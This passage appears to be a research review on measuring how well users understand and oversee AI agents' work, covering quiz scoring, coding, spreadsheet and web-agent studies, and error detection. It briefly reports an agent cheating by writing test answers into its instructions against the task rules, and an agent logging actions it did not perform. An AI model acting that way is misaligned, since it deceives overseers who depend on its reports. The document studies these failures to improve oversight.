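| Before the summary, from memory | The user followed the run or guessed well |
| After the summary, from memory | The summary told the user, or led the user to check |
| After the summary, with the log and accounts open | The user can find the answer in the time allowed |
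| A day later, from memory | The user still knows it when making other plans |

Closed-book questions suit facts that users need but wouldn't think to look up. Someone who doesn't know about the dinner has no reason to search the sent folder before promising the evening to somebody else. Open-book questions suit facts that matter only when the user would naturally check, such as the cancellation terms. These questions need a time limit, because a patient user could read all 140 steps. Five minutes is probably generous for a hotel booking.

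Comparing users' scores from memory and with the log open helps to locate a problem. Suppose users who have read the summary score 60% from memory and 90% with the log. The log contains the facts and users can find them, so a better summary might be enough. If they score only 65% with the log, the problem is in the log itself, for example because it omits subject lines.

Edgar and colleagues note that asking questions after a task avoids disturbing it but makes the test depend more on memory. If the tester waits a day, the facts can also change. The hotel may send its own confirmation, the dinner host may write back, or the user may restore something from the trash. The tester should therefore inspect the accounts again before marking the answers, and record what else the user has seen. If a deadline, such as the end of a free cancellation period, would pass during the delay, the tester has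 to tell the user in time or run the test on simulated accounts.

Different people should answer under each condition, as in the versions of SAGAT adapted for agents. With 30 people in each of the four groups and 30 in the control group, the study would need 150 participants.

### Scoring the free account

Suppose a user says the agent accepted a dinner invitation, unsubscribed from some mailing lists, saved the payment card and put the hotel stay in the calendar. The first three actions are in the answer key, but the agent never did the fourth.

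Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, had to score similar lists. They built a mixed-reality model of a city for supervising drones and had six experienced pilots manage fleets of up to 15 simulated ones. During freeze probes, they asked questions such as which buildings had drones working on them. They scored each answer with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that appear in both the answer and the record by the number that appear in either:

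Jaccard index = items in both ÷ items in either

The hotel user named three of the six material actions and invented one. Three items appear in both lists and seven appear in at least one, so the score is 3/7, or 0.43. Without the invented action, it would have been 3/6, or 0.50.

The index can give the same score for different mistakes. Someone who named all six actions and invented eight others would also score 0.43 (6/14). The tester should therefore report omissions and inventions separately alongside the score, because they call for different remedies. A user who missed the calendar access needs to be told about it, and one who wrongly believes the stay is in the calendar may miss the trip.

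The tester also has to fix some rules before reading any answers:

- "It booked a room" doesn't count as naming the non-refundable booking, because it leaves out the part that matters.
- True but unimportant remarks, such as "it compared several hotels", count neither for nor against the user.
- The key must settle how finely to divide the actions. If it listed the dinner as two items, accepting the invitation and committing the evening, and the user named both, the score would rise from 3/7 to 4/8 with no change in what the user knows.

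Projection questions need a different scoring rule. Xu and colleagues gave a pilot one point only if the prediction was consistent with the reason the pilot gave for it, so a pilot could earn the point by reasoning sensibly and still be wrong about what happened next. For the hotel, the tester can usually do better by checking predictions against the published rules of the mail service and the hotel.

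### Scoring the true-or-false statements

Suppose the same user accepts 7 of the 10 true statements and 2 of the 10 false ones. In signal detection theory, accepting a true statement is a hit and accepting a false one is a false alarm, so the user's hit rate (H) is 0.70 and false-alarm rate (F) is 0.20. On average, the user gives each answer a 90% chance of being right.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
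|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (7 hits + 8 correct rejections) ÷ 20 | 0.75 |
| Chance-corrected accuracy | (0.75 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) | 0.50 |
| d-prime | z(0.70) − z(0.20) = 0.524 + 0.842 | 1.37 |
| A-prime | 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) ÷ (4H(1 − F)) | 0.83 |
| Overconfidence | 0.90 − 0.75 | 0.15 |

Chance-corrected accuracy is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The correction uses 0.50 as the accuracy expected from guessing. If a control group has shown that people can guess 60% of the answers correctly, the tester should use 0.60 instead, which lowers the corrected score for 75% raw accuracy from 0.50 to 0.375.

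D-prime measures how well someone can tell true statements from false ones, regardless of how readily they say "true" in general. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A d-prime of 0 means the person accepts true and false statements equally often.

In McGuinness's exercise, one national team seemed the best informed because it accepted 81% of the true statements, against an average of 68% for the other four. But it also accepted 45% of the false ones, the highest rate of any team. D-prime, which separates knowledge from readiness to accept, was similar for all five teams, between 1.1 and 1.3. In the hotel case, a user who accepts nine true statements and four false ones has the same 75% accuracy as the user in the example, but believes four false statements.

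With so few statements, d-prime is unstable. If the user had accepted one more true statement, d-prime would have risen from 1.37 to 1.68. If someone accepts all the true statements or none of the false ones, it has no finite value. Edgar and colleagues therefore prefer A-prime, which runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for guessing, and works better with small samples. The formula in the table applies when the hit rate is at least as high as the false-alarm rate.

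Overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, so a negative result means people know more than they think. The confidence scale should run from 50% to 100%, because someone guessing on a true-or-false statement is right half the time. McGuinness used five verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high" and converted them to numbers afterwards. All five of his teams were underconfident, by as much as 0.26, but the size of the gap depends partly on the conversion.

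### How finely a short quiz can rank people

The user answered 15 of 20 questions correctly, but those questions are only a sample of what the tester could have asked. The Wilson interval, a standard way of estimating the uncertainty in a proportion, puts the user's true accuracy between about 0.53 (barely better than guessing) and 0.89 (close to mastery) with 95% confidence.

Other users' ranges would be similarly wide. Someone with 12 correct answers has a range of 0.39 to 0.78, which overlaps with the range of 0.70 to 0.97 for someone with 18. The calculation also treats the answers as independent, but in the hotel test, a user who missed the non-refundable rate will probably get several related statements wrong, so the real uncertainty is larger.

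Edgar and colleagues regard 20 statements as the absolute minimum. Narrowing the range around one user's score to about five points either side would take nearly 300 statements, far more than anyone could write about a hotel booking.

Their firefighter test gives another reason for caution. Among the 35 firefighters, those who got one of the 42 statements right were essentially no more likely to get the others right (the usual index of consistency was −0.01, where 1 is the maximum). Edgar and colleagues leave open whether answers about a situation should correlate, since someone may follow one part of it closely and miss another. But if the answers don't correlate, a total score is a poor basis for ranking people.

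Group averages are much more precise than individual scores. If users' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the average of 50 users is accurate to within about four points. A tester can therefore use the quiz to compare two summary designs, if the users of both designs answer the same statements about the same run.

### Weighting the answers by what is at stake

Suppose the pass mark is 80% and two users each know about five of the six material actions. One misses the non-refundable booking, and the other misses the 23 mailing lists. With equal weights, both score 5/6, or 83%, and pass.

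Now suppose the tester weights the actions by how much they matter to a traveller who pays for the trip personally: 10 for the booking, 4 each for the receipts and the calendar access, 3 each for the saved card and the dinner, and 1 for the mailing lists, for a total of 25. The user who missed the mailing lists scores 24/25, or 96%, but the user who missed the booking scores 15/25, or 60%, and fails.

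These weights would be wrong for someone whose employer pays for cancelled trips. If the booking is worth only 2 points to that person, the total falls to 17, and someone who misses the booking scores 15/17, or 88%, and passes.

Edgar and colleagues collected ratings that could serve as weights. A senior fire officer rated from 0 to 10 how important it was to answer each statement correctly, and two firefighters then made their own ratings. The firefighters' ratings agreed closely (0.86, where 1 is perfect), although both had already seen the officer's ratings, which may have increased the agreement. The researchers used the ratings only to drop statements, removing four on which the firefighters differed by three points or more and six whose average rating was below 5.

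The person the agent acts for should set the weights, since that person bears most of the consequences. The developer shouldn't set them alone, because it could make the product look better by giving little weight to whatever the agent's summary omits. When the agent works for a company, the company is the principal and may care more about the receipts than the traveller does.

Asking a user before the test to rate the importance of the saved card would reveal it, and a user who has just found out that they missed the booking may decide that it wasn't important. One solution is to ask users before the run to rate kinds of consequences, such as losing the price of a room or letting a company read their calendar, mixed with others that are unlikely to arise. The tester can then match these ratings to whatever the agent does.

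Comparing users requires scoring them all with the same weights, such as the average of all the users' ratings. The tester should also publish the unweighted scores so readers can see how much the result depends on the weights.

Even if the tester weights the questions, they still have to require correct answers about essential facts, as in a consent test. With a pass mark of 60%, the traveller who didn't know the rate was non-refundable would still have passed.

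## What users can say about work an agent has finished

Researchers have begun to question people about work an agent did for them, mostly code so far. In the most detailed study, *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small website with AI help and then tested what each student knew about the site.

### A quiz on the user's own website

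The website was a game called zic-zac-zoe, a version of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board in which each player places two symbols per turn. Students had up to 50 minutes to complete three files, for the page's structure (HTML), its appearance (CSS) and the game's rules (JavaScript). A random half had an agent that edited the files directly, let them accept or reject its edits, and summarised what it had done. The other half had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only generic snippets of a few lines, so these students had to write the code themselves or adapt the snippets.

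The researchers didn't tell the students that questions would follow. After each student submitted the site, a language model wrote 12 closed-book questions from that student's code, three of each type below. It skipped any feature the student hadn't attempted.

| Question type | What the student had to do | Agent users | Chatbot users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of names | Pick out the functions, page elements and style rules that are in their code | 70% | 79% |
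| Recall of snippets | Say which of two snippets that do the same thing is theirs | 59% | 96% |
| Purpose | Say what a snippet from their code is for | 63% | 86% |
| Change | Say what would happen if someone altered a snippet in a given way | 74% | 75% |

The four rows average about 67% for agent users and 84% for chatbot users. Overall, the two groups differed by more than 0.8 standard deviations (Cohen's d), conventionally considered a large effect.

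The gap between agent users and chatbot users was widest when they had to recognise their own snippets, which probably matters least. Agent users did little better than chance, but both snippets did the same thing, so a student who couldn't tell them apart might still have known exactly how the site worked. Chatbot users had typed or adapted their code and could recognise their own habits in it. The gap on questions about the code's purpose is more worrying. One of these asked what a function called renderBoard was for, which was to keep the displayed board in line with the state of the game.

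There was no gap on change questions. In one of them, the JavaScript found the line showing whose turn it was by its label, "status". If someone renamed the label only in the HTML, the line would never update. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, or that agent users learn how their site behaves without learning the code. Both groups missed a quarter of the questions, so ease is not an obvious explanation. But the uncertainty is about 17 percentage points either way, so there could still be a moderate gap.

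In the hotel case, a tester might ask users which site the agent booked through (recall), why it connected that site to the calendar (purpose), and whether revoking the calendar access now would cancel the room (change). Users who wrongly think it would may leave the access in place.

### What the quiz scores depend on

A language model had written the wrong options for the recall questions, so their style might have revealed that they were wrong. To check, the researchers had two students answer 12 questions without seeing the code. The students got 38% right, compared with 50% expected from random guessing, so there was no sign that the wording revealed the answers. However, the check was very small, and a score of 38% on so few questions is consistent with guessing.

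It also covered only recall. Purpose and change questions displayed the snippet, so a good programmer who had never seen the site could have worked out the answer by reading it. In both groups, students who did better on a web programming quiz before the task also did better on the comprehension questions. The groups had similar background scores, so skill doesn't explain the gap between them. But without a control group of outsiders, it is hard to tell how much of a 63% or 86% score came from knowing the project.

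Chatbot users also had less code to remember. Their JavaScript files averaged 83 lines, compared with 125 for agent users, partly because they had completed fewer of the requirements. Balepur and colleagues found that a site's completeness barely predicted comprehension, and that agent users still scored lower after adjusting for it. But among agent users, those with shorter files understood them better, so the amount of code could explain some of the gap between the groups.

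After the quiz, all the students had 20 minutes to add another way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button to their site. Everyone now had only the chatbot, and the two groups did about equally well. In the researchers' statistical model, agent users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with more complete code and lost about 20 through weaker comprehension. The model can't prove that comprehension caused the loss, because the researchers could assign students a tool but not a level of understanding.

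Still, the result is a reason not to use success on a follow-up task to measure what people know, because someone who inherits good code can extend it while understanding little of it. The first version of the site was no better a measure, since novices using the agent submitted sites as accurate as those of more skilled students.

### Copied prompts and automatic acceptance

Of the 27 agent users, 25 at some point copied the task's requirements into the prompt nearly word for word, and they averaged 65% on the quiz. The nine students who turned requirements into technical instructions, such as which kind of page element should hold a message, averaged 74%. The two groups had similar programming backgrounds, but they overlap because many students used more than one strategy.

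Students' scores also varied with how they reviewed the agent's edits. Six sometimes sent a new prompt without responding to the last edit, which accepted it automatically. They averaged 62%. Seven accepted changes file by file and averaged 78%, still below the chatbot users' average. Those seven also had stronger backgrounds, which may explain part of the difference between the two groups.

The six students who asked the agent to explain the code averaged only 64%. They may have asked because they were already lost. Balepur and colleagues call all these comparisons exploratory, and the comparisons don't show that forcing people to rephrase a prompt or review each file would teach them anything.

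The main result is also limited because it comes from one short task, done by students for course credit, with an agent that ran on a version of GPT-4.1 from April 2025. Each student sent the agent about six prompts. A newer agent might build the same site from one prompt, leaving its user with even less contact with the code, but it might also write clearer code or better summaries, so the gap could now be larger or smaller.

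Students recognised some of what they had missed. Agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did, and across both groups, students who rated their understanding higher tended to score higher on the quiz. Agent users still preferred the agent to the chatbot.

### Knowing a project and learning a skill

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers two short tasks using Trio, a code library for programs that do several things at once. None of the developers had used Trio before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took the same 14-question quiz on Trio without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (d = 0.74). That is about 15% of the available marks, although the paper reports 17%.

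These questions were about the library, whereas Balepur and colleagues asked about each student's own program. A developer who knew Trio could pass the quiz without reading any of the assistant's code. A developer might also know exactly what their own program does and still fail to find a bug in someone else's. Similarly, the user in the hotel case could understand how cancellation terms work without knowing that this room is non-refundable.

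The evidence on skills is also mixed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, compares Shen and Tamkin's result with a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. In that trial, access to an assistant raised later scores on an unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, with the gains concentrated among people who used it to explain concepts. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern. Four developers who delegated everything averaged 39%, while two who generated code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. The groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, but the contrast with the puzzled students who asked for explanations in Balepur and colleagues' study suggests that the reason for asking matters.

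Users who take a closed-book quiz at home, with no one watching, may still get outside help. According to a summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, Shen and Tamkin told participants that a quiz would follow the coding task, which gave them a reason to study. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, after a stricter warning, about 25% still used it, for both the coding and the quiz. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

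### Finding the answer in the log

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested people while they had the agent's record open. They compared their new viewer for agent runs, also called AgentGUI, with the standard dashboard for the same agent. Eight participants each read two runs, one in each viewer. In one run the agent had trained an image classifier, and in the other it had tried to improve the instructions for a model that answers medical questions.

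For each run, the researchers wrote 14 or 15 questions about what the agent did overall, how long it spent on each part, which files it produced, which commands it ran and what went wrong. Participants had five minutes to explore each viewer, and the quiz told them where to find the relevant kind of information.

| | AgentGUI | Standard dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 93% | 80% |
| Average time per question | 90 seconds | 145 seconds |

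Both differences were statistically significant, but with eight participants, one score can shift the average a lot. One participant got only 50% with the dashboard, while the other seven averaged about 84%. As in SPAM, the difference in speed is more useful than the difference in accuracy. Even with the faster viewer, answering a full set of questions took about 22 minutes. The runs had lasted between 19 and 40 minutes, so checking one this thoroughly could take as long as the run itself.

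These scores measure how well people can find information. Participants hadn't requested the work or watched the agent do it, and one who started with no knowledge of the run could still have scored 100%. The students in Balepur and colleagues' study had to answer from what they had taken in while building the site, and might have done much better with their files open. The 93% in one study and the 67% in the other therefore don't show that people understand research runs better than websites.

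A question also gives people a reason to check the agent's work, and a user at home may not have one. In one of the medical runs, the agent wrote the answers to its practice questions into the instructions it was supposed to improve, although the task forbade this. It scored 100% in practice and 42% on the real test. A reader who was asked whether the final instructions contained any answers could open the file and see them. A user who had only seen the perfect practice score might never open it. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy by type of question, so their results don't show how many people would have discovered the cheating without being asked.

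After the study, the researchers also had to correct their answer key, even though they had written questions for only four runs. They dropped one question because it had no correct answer and accepted additional answers to two others.

### Explaining what happened in a spreadsheet

The closest study outside programming is about spreadsheets. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an Excel agent called PISTA that pauses after each meaningful change, explains it and displays the formula. They compared it with a stripped-down version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Sixteen people, mostly graduate students and the rest finance professionals, each used both versions, on different tasks. In one task, the agent had to calculate the price of each order from a separate sheet of product prices.

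After each task, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why. The researchers counted the parts of each explanation that described a step or result, a cause, a formula, an error or a specific cell or value. Explanations averaged 4.38 such parts with PISTA and 2.94 with the stripped-down version, a statistically significant difference. Users of the stripped-down version talked mainly about errors.

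The count measures how much participants said, and nobody scored accuracy, so a detailed description of the wrong formula could earn as many points as one of the right formula. PISTA users had also just read a short explanation of each step, which gave them more to repeat. Participants explained more with PISTA but didn't produce noticeably better spreadsheets, completing 53% of the subtasks with it and 50% without it. One participant said they trusted PISTA more and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking.

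*From Review to Reuse* (2026) describes a study that scored participants' accounts of an agent's run against the run itself. It measured what share of the steps and tools participants named were actually in the run, and what share of those in the run they named. Participants who could view the finished run as a workflow also answered 82% of questions about the agent's process correctly, significantly more than those without that view. Scoring the spreadsheet explanations against the run in the same way would show whether users who said more also knew more.

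### Remembering who did what

People who work with an AI can know that something was done and be wrong about who did it. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The AI Memory Gap* with 184 people in Britain and the United States. Each participant came up with 40 ideas for solving problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, then wrote a sentence about each one. They used a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. They had to paste in the chatbot's words when using it and couldn't paste anything when working alone.

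About a week later, participants saw their 40 sentences again, mixed with 20 they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether the idea had been their own or had come with AI support, and did the same for the wording. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory of the earlier work. The table gives the share of correct answers, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

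| Where the idea came from | Who wrote the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92% | 92% |
| AI | Participant | 38% | 79% |
| Participant | AI | 64% | 80% |
| AI | AI | 79% | 89% |

The low figure of 38% is worse than guessing. When participants had put the chatbot's idea into their own words, most later claimed the idea as their own. Their average confidence about the source of these ideas was 80 out of 100, and it was hardly any lower when they were wrong.

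Participants said they remembered writing 39% of the unfamiliar sentences they saw about problems they had worked on, though they had written none of them. A familiar topic was apparently enough to make some of these sentences seem like theirs.

Zindulka and colleagues' participants used a chatbot and handled every idea, if only to copy it, while the hotel user delegated to an agent and never saw its reply to the dinner invitation. A week later, that user might find the acceptance in the sent folder, under their own name, and assume they wrote it. They might also credit the agent with leaving a mailing list that they left themselves. To test for these mistakes, the tester could list actions the user took, actions the agent took and plausible actions that neither took, and ask the user who did each one. The mistakes matter because a user who believes they accepted the dinner has no reason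 to change the agent's email settings.

### What these studies leave untested

Nearly all the questions in these studies are about the product someone asked for. Balepur and colleagues drew theirs from parts of the code that students had to change to complete the task. But one student's agent added styling the task hadn't called for, and another student complained that agents made changes in unexpected places. A student could have answered every question correctly without knowing about such changes.

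Zhao and colleagues came closer by asking about files and commands, but their agent worked in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the rest of the computer, so it could not email anyone or share a calendar. In another partial exception, *MemoSync* (2026), participants filled in a questionnaire about a coding agent's memory after each session. An agent's memory can affect later work even though it isn't part of the finished program. The researchers disguised their attention check as another memory item, so anyone who rated the items without reading them would fail it.

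This leaves out most of what makes the hotel case difficult. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they often try to understand an agent's behaviour by examining its output, but a user who saw only the booked room and the tidy inbox wouldn't learn about the dinner or the calendar access. There seems to be no comparable quiz for users of email or shopping agents, which can make commitments to other people on their behalf or spend their money.

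The participants' circumstances also differed from an ordinary user's. Balepur's students and Sabouri's spreadsheet users stayed with the task throughout, and Zhao's participants read runs that someone else had started. None of them left an agent to work and came back to a short message saying that the work was done. The researchers also chose the tasks, so participants had no money or appointments of their own at stake. Such stakes might make people check more carefully.

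## Whether users notice an agent's errors, and how sure they are

A quiz question can prompt people to check something they would otherwise have ignored. To avoid this, researchers can plant an error in an agent's work, or wait for one to occur, and see whether the user notices without being asked. This tests awareness indirectly, since a user who catches an error usually knows something about the work. But a user who doesn't react may still have known about the error.

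### What a missed error can mean

Suppose the hotel agent throws away a planted receipt that looks like a newsletter, and the user accepts the work without complaint. There are at least three explanations:

- **Not seen:** The user never opened the trash.
- **Not understood:** The user saw the message there but took it for advertising.
- **Not acted on:** The user recognised the receipt but decided that a small expense claim wasn't worth the trouble.

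In the last case the user knew everything the tester hoped they would, but the outcome is the same as in the other two. To tell the three cases apart, the tester can record which folders and messages the user opens, then ask what they saw and why they left it alone.

A user who rejects everything an agent produces will catch every error, so a detection test also needs runs without errors to measure how often users raise false alarms.

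The tester also has to decide what counts as an error. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of tutors who oversaw an AI assistant, points out that nobody can measure how well people detect errors without a fixed standard. When the judgement depends on values, someone has to choose that standard. For example, accepting a dinner invitation is an error only if the user didn't want to go, but a program that breaks its written requirements is wrong whatever its user thinks.

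### Six Python tasks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, complete six short tasks with a coding agent. They chose programming partly because they could check objectively whether the agent's work was correct.

In each task, participants read a list of requirements and asked the agent to write one function. They could then read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions. Before submitting the code, they had to make it pass automated checks. The researchers warned them at the start that these checks covered only basic functionality, and that passing them did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

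The agent's code was correct for two of the tasks. For another two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a requirement or failed in an unusual case. For the last two, it visibly failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants did one task of each kind, saw how their three solutions had turned out, and then did another three.

One task asked for a program to calculate what a member owed from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the task's example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this mistake. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see it, because the balance should have been zero.

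Participants resolved the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable outcomes, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the billing task. The average therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, and it isn't a general estimate of how often people catch an agent's mistakes.

Beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often delegated work to agents were not detectably better at finding defects than people who rarely did.

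### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly did to evaluate it, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

To work out how far each participant had got with each silent defect, the researchers reviewed the participants' messages to the agent, the tests they ran and the changes they made.

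| Stage reached | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk that was relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Resolved it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects without such targeted checks, which brings the total to 28.

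Participants did some extra checking in 92% of the tasks, but in 23 tasks it was only generic, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. Counting checks would therefore have overstated how well participants checked the code. One participant assumed the solution was correct because it had passed the tests. Another noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program treated uppercase and lowercase letters the same, tried it, and found that the program failed.

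Participants left 43 defects unresolved. In 34 tasks, they never produced evidence of the defect: they relied on the compulsory checks in six, made only generic checks in 23, and tested for a different problem in five. In another five tasks, they had evidence of the defect but misread it. In the last four, they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. Scoring only the finished code would wrongly count those four as failures to notice.

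Sorting people's actions into stages requires some judgement. When a second researcher independently classified about a quarter of the material, the two researchers agreed 75% of the time. The method can also miss people who read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, because silent reading leaves little trace in a log.

Participants resolved 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect in 54% of tasks, up from 31%. Practice and suspicion may both have helped. One participant had expected to pass all three tasks in the first round, learned that one had failed, and concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions".

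The first round is therefore probably the better guide to ordinary use, where nobody tells users about the hidden errors in their last three tasks. A tester can also probably plant only a few errors per person, because people are likely to look for errors once they discover that someone is planting them.

### Confidence, thoroughness and time

After each task, participants rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They chose 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect (79%).

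Participants were only slightly more confident when they resolved a silent defect than when they didn't. Their average confidence was 4.30 versus 4.12 in the first round and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second. After they saw their first-round results, their average confidence on silent-defect tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09. People can't lower a rating to account for something they never noticed, which is also a problem with self-ratings of situation awareness.

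Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions, and these ratings were more informative. People rated themselves more thorough on tasks where they spent more time and ran the code more often than they usually did. Sixteen people resolved one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they succeeded.

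A person's rating of their own checking was informative only when the researchers compared it with that person's other ratings. People who generally gave high ratings had not necessarily checked more than people who gave low ones. If one user of a hotel-booking agent rates their checking 4 and another rates theirs 3, a tester can't conclude that the first user checked more carefully. But if a user who normally answers 4 answers 2 after one run, that run may be worth reviewing.

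Even this comparison has a weakness, because participants gave the ratings after finishing the task. Being thorough may have helped them find a defect, but finding one may also have made them feel more thorough and raised their ratings.

Time on task has the same problem. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. The extra time could reflect careful checking, repairing the defect after finding it, or both. A tester who uses time as a sign of careful checking should stop the clock when the user first reports a problem.

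Typing was also a poor guide to effort. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they resolved a defect, compared with 43% when they missed it. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest people may have been reading the code or thinking about unusual cases during the pauses, although a pause in a log could equally mean that the user is looking at a phone.

Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that measured heartbeat and breathing. Across the whole group, people's eyes came to rest less often per minute in tasks where they resolved the defect (147 times, against 167). The 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other showed the opposite pattern, with their eyes coming to rest about seven more times per minute when they succeeded. The group difference therefore seems to come from comparing different people, and it would be a poor basis for alerting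 a particular user.

The heart and breathing measures did not reliably distinguish the three kinds of task, or resolved defects from missed ones. They mainly showed that people became calmer as the session went on. Averaging over a whole task could have hidden a brief reaction to something suspicious, so a more precise method might still detect one.

### Vigilance after a visible failure

Before the main study, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One recalled an AI system citing an article that didn't exist, and said the discovery "snapped me out of it". The researchers used the tasks with visible failures to test whether such a shock makes people check later work more carefully.

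Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. This could mean that a failure makes people vigilant and a single success is enough to make them relax again.

The result is fragile because the 11 tasks came from only six people and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046). The difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for each task's difficulty, but they still describe the result as suggestive.

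The drop is also larger than the end of a temporary boost would explain. Participants resolved 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure. If a failure had raised their success rate only for a while, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it fell to 9%. Chance probably explains part of the drop. Across all the tasks that followed a visible failure, participants resolved 40% of silent defects, almost the same as before one.

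### Checking answers from a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of errors in everyday web tasks, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser and lets its user watch it work, take over, or approve important actions.

In the first study, the researchers waited for errors to occur. Participants ran three tasks at once: adding a pizza to an online order, collecting all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got the pizza task wrong in 1 of 9, the recipe task in 5 of 10 and the aquarium task in 10 of 12.

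In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the right answer. Participants were even less likely to notice that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Only two did, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching.

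One participant checked a pizza order by reading the agent's log of its own work. The agent had logged adding three items, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed that it had added only two.

Other participants noticed a problem but didn't correct it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another received five of the six recipes and considered that good enough. A count of uncorrected errors would make both look inattentive, though they knew what had happened. These natural errors are more realistic than planted ones, but they make participants harder to compare, because each faced different errors and some changed the goal during the task.

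In the second study, the researchers designed three ways to summarise a finished run and asked people whether the agent's answer was correct. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each design was tested with different tasks.

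People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. It may well have been reasonable in outline, but an outline of the hotel agent's steps wouldn't show that two of the messages it threw away were receipts.

### An interface that made people surer

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested an interface built around the list of requirements and assumptions. Each entry linked to the relevant part of the log and screenshots. A green tick meant the agent had met a requirement, a yellow question mark meant an unknown, and a red cross meant a contradiction. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard display. Half of the answers were wrong.

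| | Standard display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The improvement in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the whole gain came from their accepting two more right answers with the new interface than with the standard display. The new interface may still have helped participants find errors faster.

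The new interface's effect on confidence is more worrying. With the standard display, people who accepted an answer were less confident when it was wrong, so their doubt was a useful sign of error. With the new interface, they were about equally confident whether the answer was right or wrong.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. They had prepared the ticks from the agent's log, so a requirement got a tick whenever the agent had logged it as met, even if it wasn't. A tick beside "inbox clean" could similarly reassure the hotel user without giving them any information about the receipts.

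The estimate is imprecise because participants missed only 11 errors with each interface. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in confidence on missed errors runs from almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations) to a very large effect (1.88). Participants could use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves to check the answer. Some said they wouldn't check so thoroughly in everyday life, so people may catch fewer errors outside the study.

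A design can also make people feel better informed when nobody has tested what they know. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard for developers who run several coding agents at once. The 16 developers who tried it reported better situation awareness and completed work faster, but they didn't report significantly more control or success in redirecting the agents. They may have known better which agent needed them without knowing more about what was wrong with its code. All three ratings are impressions, so a researcher would need to ask developers factual questions about each agent's work to find out what they knew.

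### Watching an agent on manipulative websites

People watching an agent work may avoid a problem without noticing it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this using dark patterns in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*. Dark patterns are designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked consent box.

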